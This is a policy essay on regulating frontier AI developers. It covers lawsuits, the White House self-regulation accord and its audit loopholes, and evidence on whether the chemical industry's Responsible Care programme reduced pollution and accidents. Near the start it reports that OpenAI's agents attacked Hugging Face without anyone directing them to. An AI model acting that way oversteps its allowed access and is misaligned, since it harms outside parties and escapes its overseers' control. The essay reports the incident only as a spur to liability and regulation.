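Plaintiffs have sought limits in court that Congress has not passed. Duball describes a class action in San Francisco by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow. They allege that the Hugging Face attack broke California's law on computer access and fraud, and they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. If a court agrees, developers would have a much stronger financial reason to contain models during testing, even where no regulator has jurisdiction. California filed its own suit over the attack in November, which could have a similar effect.

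In a second, more ambitious case in San Francisco, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger. A judge may be reluctant to stop an industry on those grounds. Courts are more used to being asked for damages over a break-in that has already happened.

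In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that models able to act autonomously could do more harm. The warning shows that Anthropic expects liability to matter, but not that the company has reduced these risks.

### Self-policing and the choice of auditor

Supporters see the accord as a practical first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a start. The accord has one advantage over the existing laws, because it clearly applies to models in training, which those laws cover poorly or not at all.

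Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies that develop them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that developers could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China.

Complexity is a reason to use expert examiners, and the accord calls for companies to hire some. The claim about existing powers is partly right, since the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic products off the market in June. But the agencies Trump named, including the FBI and the CIA, are better suited to catching people who misuse a model. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so there may have been no criminal to catch. Johnson's warning about China is a fair objection to a moratorium, but none of the four proposals in the table would impose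 one.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of their decisions. OpenAI's pauses suggest that "only" is too strong. His point about the race is better supported, since none of the accord's four layers limits the pace of development, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other developers had been calling for it to slow.

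The most practical criticism, made by Desai (2026) in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, is that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that had helped design the controls being audited, agree a narrow scope, and publish a favourable result, and still keep the same promise as a developer that commissioned a thorough audit.

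Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited audits of AI systems, so she would profit from the stricter rules she recommends. Her criticism is still sound, and the early audits that Ziosi and colleagues describe had similar conflicts of interest. The signatories could answer that they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and that it would be foolish to wait for a perfect definition before letting anyone in. That is a good reason to begin the audits now, but not to let the audited companies write the standards.

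Other industries offer a partial solution. Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties, state what they did not examine, and submit their work to outside review. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, has partnered with the certification body AIUC to offer a combined check of a company's controls and its AI agents, with new technical tests every quarter.

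Even a fully independent auditor can only report a weak safeguard, not order its repair. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the company's board, which decides whether the repair is good enough. If the committee accepts a poor repair, the auditor cannot appeal to anyone with legal authority. The White House could improve this without a new law by asking companies to send the same report to CAISI, which already tests their models. CAISI could not order a repair, but officials would know which companies had left a serious fault in place.

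## Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Nobody has yet compared AI developers that made safety pledges with similar developers that made none. Wang and colleagues, for instance, scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments. Researchers have been able to make that comparison for American chemical manufacturers because some joined Responsible Care, a large self-regulation programme, others did not, and a federal law required both groups to report their pollution.

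### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company could also hurt careful ones.

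The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's own reasons included avoiding government intervention, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbours. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

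The codes required companies to set up procedures but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

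Scholars disagreed about whether a programme like this could work. Optimists expected meetings with peers to embarrass executives into improving, and expected companies to learn cleaner methods from one another. Sceptics expected some companies to join to improve their reputation and then do little. Cunningham had already warned in *Policing Pollution* (1994) that individual companies might leave the effort to others.

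### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 of the programme's member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants. The pollution figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger factories have had to report since 1987.

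King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because the inventory includes both food colouring and a chemical weapon, and adding up pounds of pollution would have counted them equally. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

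They also had to allow for differences between plants. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much pollution a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual releases. If every plant in a branch improved equally, no plant's score would change, so a better score meant that a plant had improved faster than its peers.

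Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the ordinary variation in firms' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that membership slowed it.

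The industry's total toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the average yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care, but by only about 2 among members. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to credit Responsible Care with the members' share of the fall.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing the attention of campaigners and customers to the companies that had not joined, an effect their comparison would not show. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

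Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, partly addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. Political pressure in New Jersey, for example, might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. That pressure should not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to membership.

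Their early version covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured pollution per employee. It found no clear average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The 2013 published version covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in that sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase would cancel out roughly four years of progress. The large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

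Responsible Care was more successful at protecting the industry's reputation. Bhopal had made accidents at one chemical company more damaging to the others, but Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm decreased after the programme began. A trade association can reduce this harm by changing what people think of its members, even if the members pollute as much as before.

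### A better result on accidents

The same two economists found that Responsible Care made plants safer. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66.

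The higher figure depends on a strong assumption about what would have happened without the programme. In their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital were more common at member plants than at others, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. Their model implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a very large difference. The model showed no statistically clear effect on fatal accidents.

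A smaller reduction is still plausible, because preventing accidents often saves a company money by lowering insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company gained little by releasing less of them. If this explanation is right, voluntary programmes work best where safety already saves companies money. That would fit the case of xAI, which responded more quickly to Grok's antisemitic posts than to problems with its image tool.

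Even the reduction in accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no clear reduction. They suggest that the programme had mainly helped its early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification added

By the late 1990s the association had reason to doubt that self-assessment was enough. It introduced voluntary reviews by other companies in 1996. Two years later, campaigners telephoned member plants to ask for information the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it.

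In 2002 the association announced that every member would have to be certified by outside auditors. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a defender of the programme responded to Lenox's criticism by citing the programme's reforms, including a new security programme with third-party verification. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete audits of their headquarters and a sample of their plants.

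*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on pollution. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) likewise found no such effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

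An early draft of the pollution study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013) found that after certification, releases fell by about the same percentage among members and non-members. Members' releases fell by about 58,000 pounds more per plant, but members had released more to begin with, so comparing pounds alone could have been misleading. The draft also found hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed time to work.

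This evidence does not rule out that audits helped, especially with serious accidents, which are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, and did not require it to reach any particular level of pollution. Audits under the White House accord could have the same weakness.

The law also came to require more of what Responsible Care members had promised. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. By then, non-members had to do much of the same work, so certification could add less. The figures fit Wildeford's view that voluntary practice can become law, although they do not show that legislators copied Responsible Care.

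### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Outside checks seem to work better when a government can act on them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if government inspectors were watching them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep the promise, although they most needed to improve.

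Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. A plant that volunteers without being threatened probably already wants to improve, while one that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. This is compatible with the finding on inspections, because regular inspections give both kinds of plant a reason to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

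America's nuclear industry is the usual example of successful self-regulation. Its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and was backed from the start by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The scholar Joseph Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear operators were also few and faced less competition than chemical companies, so the regulator may not be the only reason for the industry's success.

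*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business essay by King, similarly argues that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and assess compliance clearly and impartially. Responsible Care added impartial assessors in 2005, but expulsion from a trade association remained a mild punishment.

### Acting first to prevent a law

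Companies may also regulate themselves to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea mathematically. In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay the cost of organising to demand a law. If the public organises, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much more the companies must cut.

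Companies can therefore prevent a law by offering less than it would require. They only have to do enough that campaigning for the rest is no longer worth the effort. The harder it is for the public to organise, the less companies need to offer, and if it is hard enough they need not offer anything.

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $50 million. A voluntary programme costing $20 million would cut the chance to 20% and the law's expected cost to $20 million. That saves the company $30 million in expectation, or $10 million after paying for the programme. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing to begin with, its expected cost would be $10 million, so the programme would cost more than it saved even if it removed the threat completely.

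The same calculation applies to AI pledges. The main frontier AI bills are stalled in Congress, and a developer that thinks a federal law is unlikely has less of this incentive to spend money on safeguards. A serious incident that made a law more likely would strengthen the incentive, even if Congress never passed one.

Competition between companies complicates the decision. Suppose ten companies would each pay $100 million under the law, and one company's $20 million programme lowers the chance that the law passes by only three percentage points. The programme lowers the group's expected costs by $30 million, but the company that pays for it receives only $3 million of that benefit. Each company would therefore prefer that another pay for the programme. A trade association can solve this problem if it can make every member contribute, which Responsible Care struggled to do.

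A voluntary programme that makes a law less likely to pass can still benefit the public. Suppose the law in the first example would prevent $130 million of harm. With a 50% chance of passing, its expected benefit to the public is $65 million. If the voluntary programme prevents $60 million of harm and the law still has a 20% chance of passing, the expected benefit rises to $74 million. The company and the public both gain, and they may also spend less on lobbying. But if the programme prevents only $10 million of harm, the expected benefit falls to $34 million, and the public would have been better off without the programme.

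Maxwell and colleagues show that under certain conditions, voluntary action leaves nobody worse off once lobbying costs are counted. In their model, the public can still campaign for a law if the companies offer too little. This protects the public only if it knows how much the companies have done. Otherwise, a $1 million publicity campaign might lower the chance of a law as much as the $20 million programme, and the company would have reason to choose the campaign. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, add that whether society gains also depends on which policy tools the regulator has.

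Some data support the model. Maxwell and colleagues compared releases of 17 toxic chemicals across American states from 1987 to 1992. Releases per dollar of industrial output were lower where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers treat as a sign that a law was more likely. Those groups could also have influenced companies through protests or bad publicity, so the data do not show how much of the difference came from fear of legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) notes that voluntary agreements are also common where there is no strong threat of regulation, so companies must sometimes have other motives.

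### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI developers resemble the chemical companies of 1989. An accident at one company can damage the reputation of all of them, as Bhopal did in the chemical industry. Most AI developers' pledges, like the early Responsible Care codes, also let each company decide what results to aim for and check its own compliance. Given the evidence from the chemical industry, we should not expect such pledges to reduce a risk when doing so is expensive and brings the company little benefit.

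Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than their peers, while the White House seems to have begun its AI pledges with companies that already did much of what it asked. Comparing members with non-members would therefore tend to make Responsible Care look less effective than it was and the AI pledges look more effective than they were.

The risks of AI are also harder to measure. Chemists could estimate how toxic a substance was, and serious accidents at chemical plants were common enough that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 to study. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and waiting for such data would mean letting the catastrophes happen. AI models also change so quickly that a ten-year study like King and Lenox's would cover many generations of them.

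There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, which makes statistical comparison harder. Their small number could also make self-regulation easier, because a small group can notice more easily when a member is not contributing. The nuclear industry had that advantage too, but it also had a regulator that could close a plant.

The biggest obstacle to repeating the chemical studies for AI is the lack of measurements. Manufacturers had to report their chemical releases whether or not they joined Responsible Care, and this reporting started before the program did. Researchers therefore had figures for members and non-members from before and after it began. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

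The reports may also have changed companies' behaviour. Maxwell and colleagues cite research which found that companies' share prices fell when the government first published the pollution figures in 1989. The companies with the largest falls later cut their pollution more than their peers did. This could help explain why the whole industry improved, including firms that had made no pledges.

A law could create a similar record for AI by requiring every frontier developer to report results from the same outside test of its safeguards, whether or not it had signed a pledge. If reporting began before the next pledge, researchers could test whether signatories improved faster than non-signatories. The test would have to change as attackers found new methods, so researchers would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while to keep the results comparable.
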